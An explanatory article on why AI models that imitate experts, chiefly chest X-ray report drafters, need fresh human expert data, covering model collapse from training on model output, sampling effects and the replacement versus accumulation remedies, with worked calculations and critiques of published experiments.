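# Why models that imitate experts depend on fresh data from human experts

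## What an expert-imitating model learns, and where its data come from

An expert-imitating model is a computer program that developers train to reproduce what practitioners did or said in recorded cases. Translation systems imitate human translators, coding assistants imitate programmers, and a growing number of medical products imitate radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Developers do not have to write down the rules of the job, which experts often cannot state, because the model learns from a large collection of finished work. The model therefore depends on the people who produce that work. If they stop practising, or begin from the model's drafts, the collection fills with the output of earlier models, and later models learn from that.

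Chest X-ray reporting is a convenient example because hospitals store each image with its report. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, a system from Microsoft and Mayo Clinic that drafts these reports, and gives an unusually full account of where its data came from.

### Learning from recorded answers

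Each training example pairs a case with a target. The case is roughly what the radiologist had to go on. For MAIRA-X, this includes the current front and side images, any earlier image and report, and the reason for the examination. The target is what the radiologist then wrote in the "Findings" section, the part of a report that describes what is visible. This is called supervised learning, which *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes as learning to classify from training examples. In report writing, the model classifies by choosing the next word.

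Training proceeds a word at a time (strictly, a fragment of a word). The model receives the case and the opening words of the radiologist's report, and computes a probability for every word that could follow. The training program then looks up the word that the radiologist chose and charges a penalty, which is large if the model gave that word a low probability. For a report of n words, w₁ to wₙ, the total penalty or "loss" is

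loss = −[log p(w₁ | case) + log p(w₂ | case, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | case, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the radiologist wrote "no pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lungs. If the model gave "effusion" a probability of 0.9 after "no pleural", that word adds about 0.1 to the loss, whereas at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, then goes on to the next batch of reports. Sharma and colleagues went through about 2.08 million studies once in this way and found that further passes brought no improvement.

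The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often radiologists used each word in similar cases, and nothing in the formula refers to the patient. Suppose radiologists mention a certain faint rib fracture in seven of every ten films that show it. A perfect imitator would also mention it about seven times in ten, because training treats the three reports that omit it as correct too. The model therefore learns radiologists' omissions and phrasing along with their knowledge.

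The model learns rare findings worst under this scheme because they contribute few terms to the total loss. In the Mayo Clinic archive, 8.4% of all recorded catheters and tubes were misplaced, which is the finding a doctor most needs to know about. MAIRA-X reported misplacement poorly, and Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the shortage of examples, although they had already doubled the weight of those cases in training.

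### From the reading room to the archive and back

The training data come from work that radiologists do in the reading room to care for patients, not to train models. A radiologist opens the images, looks through the patient's history and dictates a report. The hospital's software files the report in the patient's record, and other doctors act on it.

Mayo Clinic's archive held about 3.1 million chest X-ray studies from 806,000 patients, all from 2007 to 2023. The developers used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to sort each report into sections, remove duplicates and identifying details, and add to the findings any observations that the radiologist had put only in the summary. Around 300,000 reports contained four words or fewer, nearly all of them normal, and on radiologists' advice the team replaced the short normal reports with one standard three-sentence text. About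 2.6 million studies remained after filtering, and four fifths of those became the training set. So even a training set of reports that predate automatic drafts can contain a machine's wording, and this one had lost some of its variety before training began.

The human part of the archive also had flaws. When radiologists re-read 600 of the original reports, they marked at least one error in about 15% of them. That figure probably overstates the rate in the whole archive, because the developers had chosen half of the sample for its catheters and tubes, which make a film harder to read. Expert records are evidence of what experts judged, and the radiologists who re-read these reports often differed in their judgments. Three of them checked each report, and about 85% of the corrections came from only one of the three.

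Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago-based hospital system, has deployed a model that likewise learned from the institution's own reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how it is used. When a scan is complete, a server receives the images and clinical details, and the model drafts a report within seconds. The draft appears in a template inside the program that radiologists already use for dictation. The radiologist checks it against the images, edits it and finalises it, and a database logs both the draft and the final version. One of the model's inputs is the name of the radiologist on duty, which presumably helps the draft resemble what that person would have written. In Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Samir Abboud, the system's chief of emergency radiology, says he now checks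 AI-written reports instead of dictating his own.

The finalised report then goes into the patient's record, where a dictated one would have gone, and the archive begins to change. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, give an example of what may follow. A patient has a small, barely visible pneumothorax, a pocket of air beside the lung that can cause it to collapse. Several drafts in a row read "no acute findings" and nobody corrects them. When developers next collect training data, those reports enter as examples of normal films. The error appears only as a finding that is reported less and less often, so there is no wrong statement for anyone to catch.

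Sharma and colleagues planned to deploy MAIRA-X at Mayo Clinic, then collect more cases of misplaced tubes and use them to improve the model. They did not specify whether radiologists would write the reports on those cases with or without a draft, although this would greatly affect the quality of the next training set. A *generation* is one complete round in which developers train a model, use it to produce data and train the next model on those data.

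It is uncertain how far real archives have moved along this path. He and colleagues cite a figure that 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work, but this covers documentation of every kind. They also concede that their version of the loop was controlled and accelerated, and that contamination in practice may be more gradual. Commercial X-ray drafting is still at an early stage. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reported that the company Aidoc was developing preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. Its competitor Harrison.ai trained the image-reading part of an earlier model on about six million image-report pairs, according to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Harrison.ai's drafting product is still investigational and has not been cleared by the US regulator, according to its press release *Harrison.ai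 Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026). An archive that closes in 2023 should therefore contain very few drafts by such systems, while one that closes in 2030 could contain a great many.

### Three kinds of record

*Unaided expert work* is a record that an expert made without the help of the model or its predecessors. New records of this kind are *fresh expert data*. The standard example is a radiologist's dictated report. The judgement behind it is an *unaided reading*, which the radiologist reached before or without seeing the model's output.

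*Model-influenced data* are records written by people who had seen or edited a model's output. These include every report that a Northwestern radiologist builds from a model's draft, even if the radiologist changed nothing because the draft was right. *Synthetic data* are a model's own output, which developers use for training without an expert's involvement. The reports from the Mayo Clinic that GPT-4o tidied don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because a radiologist made the judgement and the model supplied some of the wording.

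The middle category matters most for the near future. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, found that most reported uses of AI in report writing are assistive, with a radiologist still responsible for the text. Harrison.ai likewise says that radiologists review, edit and approve every report its product drafts. New radiology records will therefore more often be model-influenced than purely synthetic. It is hard to tell from the records alone how much of the expert's own judgement they preserve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study that they could not directly compare an edited draft with a report that a radiologist had written independently. The hospital trial in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) avoided this problem by having one junior radiologist write a report with the model's draft and another write one without it for every patient.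 Few hospitals will pay for two readings of every film. Without second readings, or at least a lasting label on each report, later developers cannot separate the categories in an archive of signed reports.

Unaided work can become scarce because experts retire or change occupation. It can also become scarce even if every radiologist stays, because all of them now work from the software's drafts. The hospital then files as many reports as before, but none of them is unaided. This could happen within months of installing the software. A hospital could also reverse it quickly by reserving some films for unaided reading, provided that its radiologists can still do the job well alone.

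A failure to train newcomers would take longer to notice and repair. In the hospital described in *From Bench to Bedside*, junior doctors draft reports and senior radiologists revise them. Huang and colleagues compare their system to this arrangement, with the model in the trainee's place. If a model writes the first drafts, juniors may lose the practice that teaches them to read films, and the gap in their skills would become clear only as the seniors retired.

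### What fresh expert data do

The first reason to use fresh expert data is to keep the model close to past expert practice. A model trained on its predecessor's reports learns the predecessor's mistakes and adds some of its own. Over successive retrainings, it moves away from sound expert practice, which is called *model drift*. In the severe form, *model collapse*, the model loses accuracy and variety, starting with rare cases. Human records in the training set counteract this because they still contain small pneumothoraces and misplaced tubes at roughly their true frequency. Old records can do this too, and as long as the job stays the same, a radiologist's report from 2015 works as well as one from last week.

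The second job is to bring in changes in the task, meaning changes in the world that alter the right answer. Records made before such a change don't show it. He and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of reports that radiologists at a Boston hospital wrote, by their account, between 2011 and 2016. Those reports describe many cases of pneumonia but none of COVID-19. A model trained only on them could fluently describe the hazy patches on a film from 2020, but it would have no example of a radiologist connecting them with the new disease. Challen and colleagues made the general point before the pandemic. After a drug safety alert, a programmer can rewrite a system that runs on explicit rules. A system that learned from data may go on recommending the withdrawn drug, because no earlier records of the new practice exist for retraining, and updating expert-checked data is costly.

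That argument is weaker today than it was in 2019. Developers can now instruct a language model in plain words, as Sharma and colleagues did when they told MAIRA-X to report catheters and tubes explicitly. A hospital could add a sentence about a new guideline to these instructions in an afternoon. This ought to work for changes that can be described in a sentence. It is less promising for teaching a model what an unfamiliar disease looks like, which radiologists themselves learn by seeing many films and later finding out what the patients had.

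If developers keep their old archives, drift alone is a weak reason to keep radiologists practising, and changes in the task are a better one.

### The dependence claim

The claim that such models depend on fresh data from human experts can be made specific enough to test by comparing two lines of models. Both lines start from the same model and archive, and at each generation both receive the same number of new cases from the hospital's current patients. The new reports in the supplied line include some fresh expert data, while those in the cut-off line are all synthetic or model-influenced. If the claim is right, after some number of generations the cut-off line will be less accurate than the supplied line on current cases, and the gap will appear first on rare findings and on whatever has changed in the task.

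The model's accuracy must be measured against evidence the model did not influence. Several radiologists could read the test films without its help, or later evidence such as a CT scan could settle what each film showed. Agreement with the hospital's latest reports would not be a valid measure, because radiologists would have written many of them from the model's drafts, and a model that had drifted could still agree with them very well.

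The claim would be false for chest X-rays if the cut-off line kept pace over many generations, including on rare findings and through at least one real change in the task. Other results would only narrow it. If model-influenced reports served as well as unaided ones, the models would still need radiologists, but the radiologists could work with a model's help. If the cut-off line fell behind only after a new disease or device appeared, hospitals would need fresh expert data at those times and could rely on archived data in between. A single model's good performance on films from its own period would not settle the question, because nobody has yet retrained that model on its own output. A model that outscores the average radiologist today would not settle it either.

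In a stronger version, he and his colleagues want every retraining to include a minimum proportion of verified human-written data. A developer who keeps two million human reports and adds twenty million synthetic ones still has the same amount of human data, but its share has fallen from 100% to about 9%. If the share matters, developers need more expert work as they add synthetic reports, whereas a hospital could collect a fixed amount once and keep it, at least until the task changed. Both versions apply to work like radiology, where the right answer is expensive to establish, and are much weaker where a cheap test can check the output.

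## How repeated training on model output loses rare cases

A hospital that stopped collecting fresh expert data could still keep its old archive and add model output to it, an approach called *accumulation*. Researchers often study a harsher case, *replacement*, in which developers discard the earlier data at each generation and train the new model only on its predecessor's output. A hospital is unlikely to use pure replacement, but the case is useful because it isolates the effect of copying. With no human reports left in the training set, nothing can restore what one model fails to pass on to the next.

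Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases, or "tails", of the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. They trace both stages to three kinds of error that arise while one model is learning and pass to the next through the data it produces.

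### Three sources of error

*Sampling error*, which Shumailov and colleagues call statistical approximation error, arises because every training set is finite. A collection of 1,000 reports may by chance contain no example of a rare finding, or three where one would be typical. The model learns the frequencies in that collection, and the reports it writes repeat them with further random variation. The error would vanish if the sample were infinitely large.

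*Expressivity error* occurs when a model's form is too simple for the data. The standard example is a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. If normal X-ray reports were about 10 words long and abnormal ones about 60, a single curve would centre on a length in between, where there are hardly any real reports. The next model has the same form and is trained on data that already follow a single curve, so it fits them well. Without the other errors, all the damage therefore happens in the first generation. Later training doesn't repair it, because the data no longer have two humps.

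*Approximation error* comes from the training procedure. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the usual method of making many small adjustments favours some solutions over others, and the loss it minimises may be a poor measure of what the model should learn. This error can go in the same direction in every round of training. If each model mentions a finding 20% less often than the reports it was trained on, then after four rounds the finding appears at 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its original frequency.

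The errors also interact. A more flexible model can follow the true pattern more closely, but it can also copy chance features of one sample, which then enter the next training set as if they were facts about patients.

### One report in a thousand

Sampling error is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose that 1 report in 1,000 mentions a certain finding, and that a model which has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new reports. Each report lacks the finding with probability 0.999, so the chance that all of them lack it is

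0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model estimates probabilities only by counting, and the finding appears in none of its 1,000 training reports, the model assigns it a probability of zero. It then generates no reports that mention the finding, so the count is zero again in the next training set. Only data from outside this loop could bring the finding back.

On average, chance leaves the finding's frequency unchanged. In the 63% of cases where the finding survives, it appears about 1.6 times per 1,000 reports, which balances the cases where it is gone. But a count can recover from two or three and not from zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that a counting process of this kind must end with every report identical, and that each type of report's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The rare finding therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of filling the whole archive and a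 999 in 1,000 chance of disappearing.

How long this takes depends on the number of cases at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the speed. If the original data contain λ cases of something rare, the chance that it has vanished after k generations is approximately

exp(−λ·gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and each later g is 1 − exp(−previous g)

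The first four values of g are 1, 0.63, 0.47 and 0.37, which gives these chances of loss:

| Cases in the original data | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 63% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 50 | practically nil | practically nil | practically nil | practically nil |

The risk of losing a rare finding to sampling error depends on the absolute number of cases and hardly at all on their proportion. In a training set the size of the Mayo Clinic's, about two million studies, a finding present in 1 of 1,000 reports would appear about 2,000 times, and sampling error alone would not erase it in as many retrainings as a hospital might carry out. The findings at risk are those with only a handful of cases in the entire archive.

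A language model also loses rare cases less permanently than a counting model does. It gives every possible word at least a tiny probability, and it has usually been trained on a great deal of other text before its first radiology report, so it could in principle mention a disease that never appeared in its training reports.

### Why sampling error alone is slow

The same slowness appears in measurements that vary continuously, such as the length of a report. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to n values, draws n new values from the curve, and passes them on. The spread of the curve is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A sample's values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the usual maximum-likelihood estimate comes out a little low, and on average

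variance after k generations = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 1,000, four generations remove 0.4% of the variance. Removing half takes about 693 generations, or 693 years for a hospital that retrains once a year.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, and the variance then stays constant on average. Any single line of models still loses its variance eventually, because the random changes multiply. For example, a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% leaves 75% of the starting value. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually reaches zero even with the corrected estimate. Suresh and colleagues found that the time required grows roughly in proportion to n, and concluded that these simple models forget slowly when samples are large and the fitting is close to optimal.

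Larger samples in later generations slow the loss further. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance survives indefinitely only if the dataset grows faster than linearly. A generation with M samples loses about 1/M of the variance. If M rises as 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on, the losses add up to 1/1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly. If M grows as the square of the generation number, the sum stays finite, so some variance survives.

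*Context Collapse* also qualifies the more alarming half of the theorem in the 2024 article, that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original data grows without limit. The paper reports that this distance settles down in almost every individual line of models. Both results can hold because a few lines with very large distances can dominate the average. For a hospital with one line of models, the loss of variety is the more relevant danger.

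These mathematical results describe what happens in the long run. If a model collapses within four or five generations of training on thousands of reports, the main cause must be something other than finite samples.

### What happens when developers sample only likely words

One possible cause is the way developers generate text from a model. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a program picks one. Picking strictly by those probabilities reproduces the variety in the training data but occasionally produces an odd word, so developers usually restrict the choice. They may lower the "temperature" T, a setting that replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. They may also keep only the k most likely words ("top-k"), or the smallest group of words whose probabilities reach some total ("top-p"). *Reviewing Model Collapse and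 Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that a low temperature and tight top-k or top-p limits remove rare outputs from the text that becomes the next training set.

The effect compounds quickly. If human reports follow "There is" with "no" 95% of the time and with "a" 5% of the time, as in "a small pneumothorax", a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly writes "a" only 1.5% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. A successor that learns from this text and samples in the same way writes it 0.25% of the time, the next one 0.02%, and the one after that about once in 200,000 reports. This happens even when every model learns its training data perfectly, so more model-written text would not help. A top-p limit of 0.95 can be more abrupt, because a word with 96% of the probability reaches the limit alone and the program never picks anything else.

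Some developers use beam search, which follows a few of the most probable continuations and returns the most probable complete text it finds. If radiologists mention a faint rib fracture in seven films out of ten, a model using beam search would tend to mention it in all ten, and it would tend to omit a sign that they mention in only three. A model that sees the film is least likely to miss obvious findings, because the correct word is also the likely one. It would lose subtle findings first, and doctors most need a second opinion on those.

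### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

In the best-known demonstration of collapse, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. The model had already learned from general text, and they trained it further (fine-tuned it) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations in each of five separate runs.

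They measured quality by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 on human text means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain of each word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a higher figure means a worse fit. Perplexity on the original test text rose from about 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles, but only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of the original data into the training data for every generation.

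The rise from 20 to 28 was real damage, but 28 is still far below the untuned model's 115. The examples look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture, with some confusion over dates. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models lost rare but correct text and wrote more and more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability. They also produced a growing number of nonsensical passages that the original model would never have written.

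Each continuation started from a block of a human article, so some human variety re-entered at every generation, which made the test milder than it sounds. Generating the text with a five-way beam search made it harsher. Beam search is prone to repetition, so the team penalised repeated phrases to check whether repetition was causing the collapse. Perplexity then roughly doubled compared with the original runs, which rules out simple repetition as the cause. However, a repetition penalty also pushes a model towards less suitable words, so the check does not show how unrestricted sampling would have turned out. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) later changed only one symbol in the notation.

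Image generators had already shown the same tendency. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues trained generators in a fully synthetic loop, with no human-made images after the first generation, and in other loops that mixed human-made and synthetic images. According to Suresh and colleagues, the paper also showed that the variance goes to zero in the simple bell-curve case. The title compares the loop to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

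These experiments showed that collapse can happen when model output replaces earlier training data. The models used were tiny or old by 2026 standards, and Shumailov and colleagues did not train a large model from scratch, partly because of the cost. They argued that larger models would behave the same way but did not test this.

### The loop in medical records

Most discussion of the same loop in hospitals has been speculative. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, for example, is a theoretical paper arguing that unlabelled machine-written notes could gradually wear away rare disease patterns. In a preprint posted in January 2026, He and colleagues ran the loop and measured the result.

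The researchers' largest experiment started from 216,307 chest X-ray reports in the MIMIC-CXR collection and GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They fine-tuned the first model on the human reports, then had it write an equal number of new ones from the heading "Findings" alone, without an X-ray to describe. The next model learned only from those reports, and the process continued for four generations. Each model started from the same copy of GPT-2, saved before any radiology training, so any decline must have come through the data rather than from training one model for longer.

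The vocabulary of the reports shrank from 12,078 distinct words to about 200. In the last generation, 95% of the reports followed one narrow template. In the sample that He and colleagues examined, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the reports, which mentioned little besides pneumonia, effusion and enlarged hearts.

Sampling error cannot account for this. Even a finding in 1 of every 1,000 reports would have started with about 216 cases, and by the formula from Suresh and colleagues, the chance of losing them all in four generations is about e⁻⁸¹, effectively zero. But the team sampled the reports at a temperature of 0.7 with top-k and top-p limits. In the "There is a" calculation above, a 5% phrase all but disappears in four rounds at the same temperature. Narrow sampling therefore likely caused much of the loss, probably alongside errors in training. The GPT-2 report experiments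 all used these settings, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

Results varied more for other kinds of record. On 790 general clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222, and perplexity on human notes rose from 17 to 787, more than quadrupling in the first synthetic generation. The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger and more recent model, on the records of 1,000 glaucoma patients in Beijing. Here the vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456. A developer who monitored only vocabulary size would have mistaken this for an improvement, but the added words were largely irrelevant. Terms for the subtypes of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer, and the distinctions that doctors use to choose a treatment had largely disappeared.

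#### Reports written from real films

The experiment closest to a real report-drafting product used a model that took the patient's X-ray as input. He et al. trained R2GenGPT, which connects an image-reading network to the language model Llama 2, on the same 9,781 real films at every generation. Only the reports it learned from were synthetic. One might expect the real films to keep the reports accurate, because a collapsed lung is still visible on the film even if an earlier model described it badly.

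Vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94, and the share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. A likely reason is that the training loss depends only on the recorded words. Once those words are almost the same for every film, the model can predict them without using the film.

The model's detection rate for pleural effusion fell from 83% to nearly zero, and its rates for consolidation, fluid in the lung tissue, and enlarged hearts all fell below 10%. False reassurance, which the study defines as a report of "no acute findings" when dangerous disease was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so most of the additional harm came from omissions.

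#### Discharge summaries

In another experiment, two physicians edited machine-written discharge summaries, which hospitals prepare when a patient goes home. Each physician corrected 100 summaries, covering 25 patients and four generations, without knowing which generation wrote each one. The physicians changed 56.8% of the characters in summaries from the model trained on human records. They changed 65.4% in the next generation and an average of 87.6% in the last two, by which point they kept less than 22% of the machine's text.

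The decline is steep, but the model was poor to begin with. Physicians had to rewrite more than half of its text even when it had learned from human summaries, so it was never close to a product that a hospital would buy. A model that started out better might stay usable for longer, or it might lose more quality before anyone abandoned it.

#### Synthetic X-rays

He and colleagues also trained an image generator on 5,534 small X-ray images and then on its own output. The generated images became steadily less like real X-rays, with a standard measure of the difference rising from 22.9 in the first synthetic generation to 115.9 in the fourth. Signs of pneumonia and consolidation faded, while signs of more common conditions remained. The apparent share of male patients rose from 53% to about 70% because a small imbalance in the first set of images grew with each generation.

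Even after one generation of copying, diagnostic programs trained on 5,000 synthetic films did worse on real films than programs trained on 5,000 real ones, particularly at recognising lung lesions, effusions and fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic films to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance.

### The remedies they tried

To test remedies, He and colleagues returned to GPT-2 and trained it on 5,000 reports at each generation. They first replaced some of the synthetic reports with human ones, drawn afresh each time from the original collection. With no human reports, perplexity on human text was 211.5 after four generations, about 39 times its starting value. It was 8.2 with 25% human reports, 6.8 with 50%, and 6.2 with 75%, so the first quarter of human data produced nearly all of the improvement on this measure.

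The human data did not help preserve vocabulary, however. The fully synthetic line ended with 62 distinct words, and the line with 25% human reports ended with 43. The two measures can diverge because perplexity tests how well the model predicts human text, while vocabulary counts the distinct words it writes when the program samples narrowly. A model may still predict a rare word well in human text but almost never write it. This matters a great deal for a drafting system because radiologists and later models see only what it writes.

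Testing a model on records from its own training loop is misleading. After four generations of fully synthetic training, the model's perplexity was 1.08 on its own output, close to the best possible value of 1, but over 200 on human reports.

Producing more synthetic reports did not help. When the team increased the supply step by step to 25,000 reports, perplexity on human text ended at 346.6, compared with 211.5 for the constant supply, and vocabulary reached only 84 words. The team concluded that more synthetic data made the model worse, but the evidence for that is weak because the spread around the 211.5 was about 209. The figures do support the more modest claim that the extra reports gave no protection, as one would expect if narrow sampling or training errors were responsible, because larger samples reduce sampling error but correct neither of those problems.

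The third remedy was a filter. The team used a larger version of GPT-2 to convert each report into a list of numbers that represented its content, then compared the lists. They kept the three quarters of synthetic reports that most resembled human ones, and favored the most unusual human reports because the loop was losing rare cases. With human reports again at 25% of the training set, the filter raised the final vocabulary from 43 words to 93, though perplexity barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.1. In the image experiments, it improved picture quality by 40% and nearly matched the result of using 50% real films without a filter.

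Choosing unusual human reports is a sensible way to use a limited supply. But a vocabulary of 93 words is still far too small for a radiology department, and the filter needs a collection of human reports to compare against. All the human data in these remedies came from the old archive, so the results give hospitals a reason to keep their records but don't yet show whether radiologists must keep writing new reports.

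### How far to trust the medical results

Some figures in the preprint conflict. The composite safety score falls from 0.843 to 0.381, a drop of 55%. One passage gives that percentage, but another gives 70%. The share of films that the first image-reading model labeled normal is 60% in one place and 40.1% in another.

The results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) are harder to reconcile. The model's detection of it fell from 82% to 30% by one measure, but the share of reports that identify one rose from 34.2% to 95.2% by another. The authors interpret the rise as the model hallucinating collapsed lungs. Yet by the last generation, 95.2% of reports also described the film as normal, which is inconsistent with a collapsed lung.

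The counting method is a likely explanation. The program searched for the name of a disease and then looked back 30 characters for a word such as "no". Radiologists often write "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", where "no" comes more than 40 characters before "pneumothorax". A program with that rule would miss the "no" and record a pneumothorax. If the model had converged on a sentence like this, nearly every report would count as both normal and positive for pneumothorax. This is an inference from the published method, and someone with the generated reports could check it in minutes.

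The false-reassurance figure of 40.3% is also hard to interpret. If 95% of all reports called the film normal, we would expect false reassurance on far more than 40% of the films that showed serious disease. The figures are easier to reconcile if the 40.3% is a share of all reports, including those on healthy patients, or if it counts only a narrower set of phrases. The rise from 13.3% is probably real, but 40.3% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that such a model would miss a given patient's collapsed lung.

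The evidence for the loss of variety is stronger, because counting distinct words or identical reports requires no judgement about negation. Those counts fell by around 99% in the image-reading experiment. The cause is less certain, because the model wrote its reports by beam search, with a minimum length and strong penalties for repetition, which may also have narrowed its output. Running the same loop with unrestricted sampling would take little effort and would show how much of the collapse comes from training on synthetic reports itself.

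A larger limitation is that the study differs from hospital practice. In their main experiments, He and colleagues discarded every human report after the first generation, whereas a real archive would still hold them. They also trained each new model on reports that no physician had corrected. Two physicians did rewrite the discharge summaries, roughly as a hospital would ask its staff to do, but He and colleagues used the corrected versions only to measure the damage.

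## How much human data keeps retraining stable

A hospital could keep its human reports, which He and colleagues discarded, and retrain under accumulation. Or it could give every training set a *fixed share* of new human reports and let the latest model write the rest. Both methods limit the errors that build up under replacement, and in simple models we can calculate by how much.

### The same error under three regimes

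Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. The argument is easiest to follow when the model learns only one number, such as the average width of a healthy heart on an X-ray. The first model estimates this width from a finite set of measurements made by people, so its estimate is off by a chance amount e₁. It then generates the same number of new measurements, scattered around its estimate, to train the next model.

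Under replacement, the second model is trained only on those generated measurements. Its estimate carries over e₁ and adds a new chance error, e₂, so it is off by e₁ + e₂. After n generations the error is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. These errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error is n times that of the first model.

Under accumulation, half of the second training set is still human. The human half centres on an error of e₁ and the synthetic half on e₁ + e₂, which averages to e₁ + e₂/2. The second model then adds a third batch, centred on e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃, and the average of all three batches is off by e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. The pattern continues, because each new batch is a smaller part of a growing pile. For a regression with d measurements per case, T cases per generation and noise of variance σ², the expected squared errors are

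replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved the replacement formula in an earlier paper, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended its method to accumulation.

The same reasoning applies when a fixed fraction a of each training set is new human data. Only 1 − a of the previous model's error carries over, so the square of an error from m generations ago shrinks to (1 − a)²ᵐ of its original value. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, found that errors fade at the same rate, up to constant factors, in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The table gives the squared error in the one-number example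 as a multiple of the first model's.

| Regime | After 4 generations | After 10 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 | none |
| Replacement, with a synthetic set that grows each time | 2.08 | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Fixed share, 10% new human data | 3.00 | 4.62 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Fixed share, 50% new human data | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Accumulation, no new human data | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

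Accumulation with no new human records does better here than a 10% share of new ones. It keeps the whole original archive, whereas the fixed-share regime discards earlier records. A hospital could both keep its archive and add new records. Without new records, however, accumulation never brings the error below its starting value, because the generated measurements contain no new information about patients.

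The second row, where the synthetic set grows, rules out the explanation that accumulation helps because later models have more data. With ten times as many synthetic records, the error grows more slowly, but still without limit. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, examined how widely the 1.64 limit applies beyond linear regression.

### Tests on stories, molecules and faces

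Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Their smallest model, with 9 million parameters, started at a perplexity of about 6.2. Under replacement, this rose to 10.9 by the fourth generation and 18.4 by the tenth. Under accumulation, it fell slightly to 5.7 by the fourth, probably because the larger dataset meant more training updates per generation. Perplexity reached 8.8 with a synthetic dataset that grew to the same size, so the difference came from keeping the original stories rather than from the amount of text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but provides little evidence about human writing in particular.

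In a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, the error stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. In a model that generates pictures of faces, the error rose even under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement, and the faces gradually lost glasses and other accessories. The face model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to represent them but rarely generated them. Similarly, He and colleagues' mixture of human and synthetic reports kept perplexity low while the vocabulary shrank.

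Khelifa and colleagues tested fixed shares of new data, using artificial data that formed several clusters. After 20 generations with 10% new data, the generated points had scattered widely around the true clusters. With 50% they had spread moderately, and with 90% they had hardly moved. The hospital simulations produced too little scatter, so a developer who checks only for that loss of variety could miss this excess scatter.

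### Errors that always point the same way

The 1.64 limit depends on errors cancelling out, which doesn't happen with narrow sampling because every model sampled at a low temperature underuses the same rare phrases. In the earlier example, "a" followed "There is" 5% of the time in human reports, and the program sampled at a temperature of 0.7. With equal batches under accumulation, the phrase's frequency in the training data falls to 1.9% by the fourth generation and 0.9% by the tenth. Replacement would have nearly eliminated the phrase by the fifth generation, so keeping the archive helps a great deal, but the frequency still falls toward zero.

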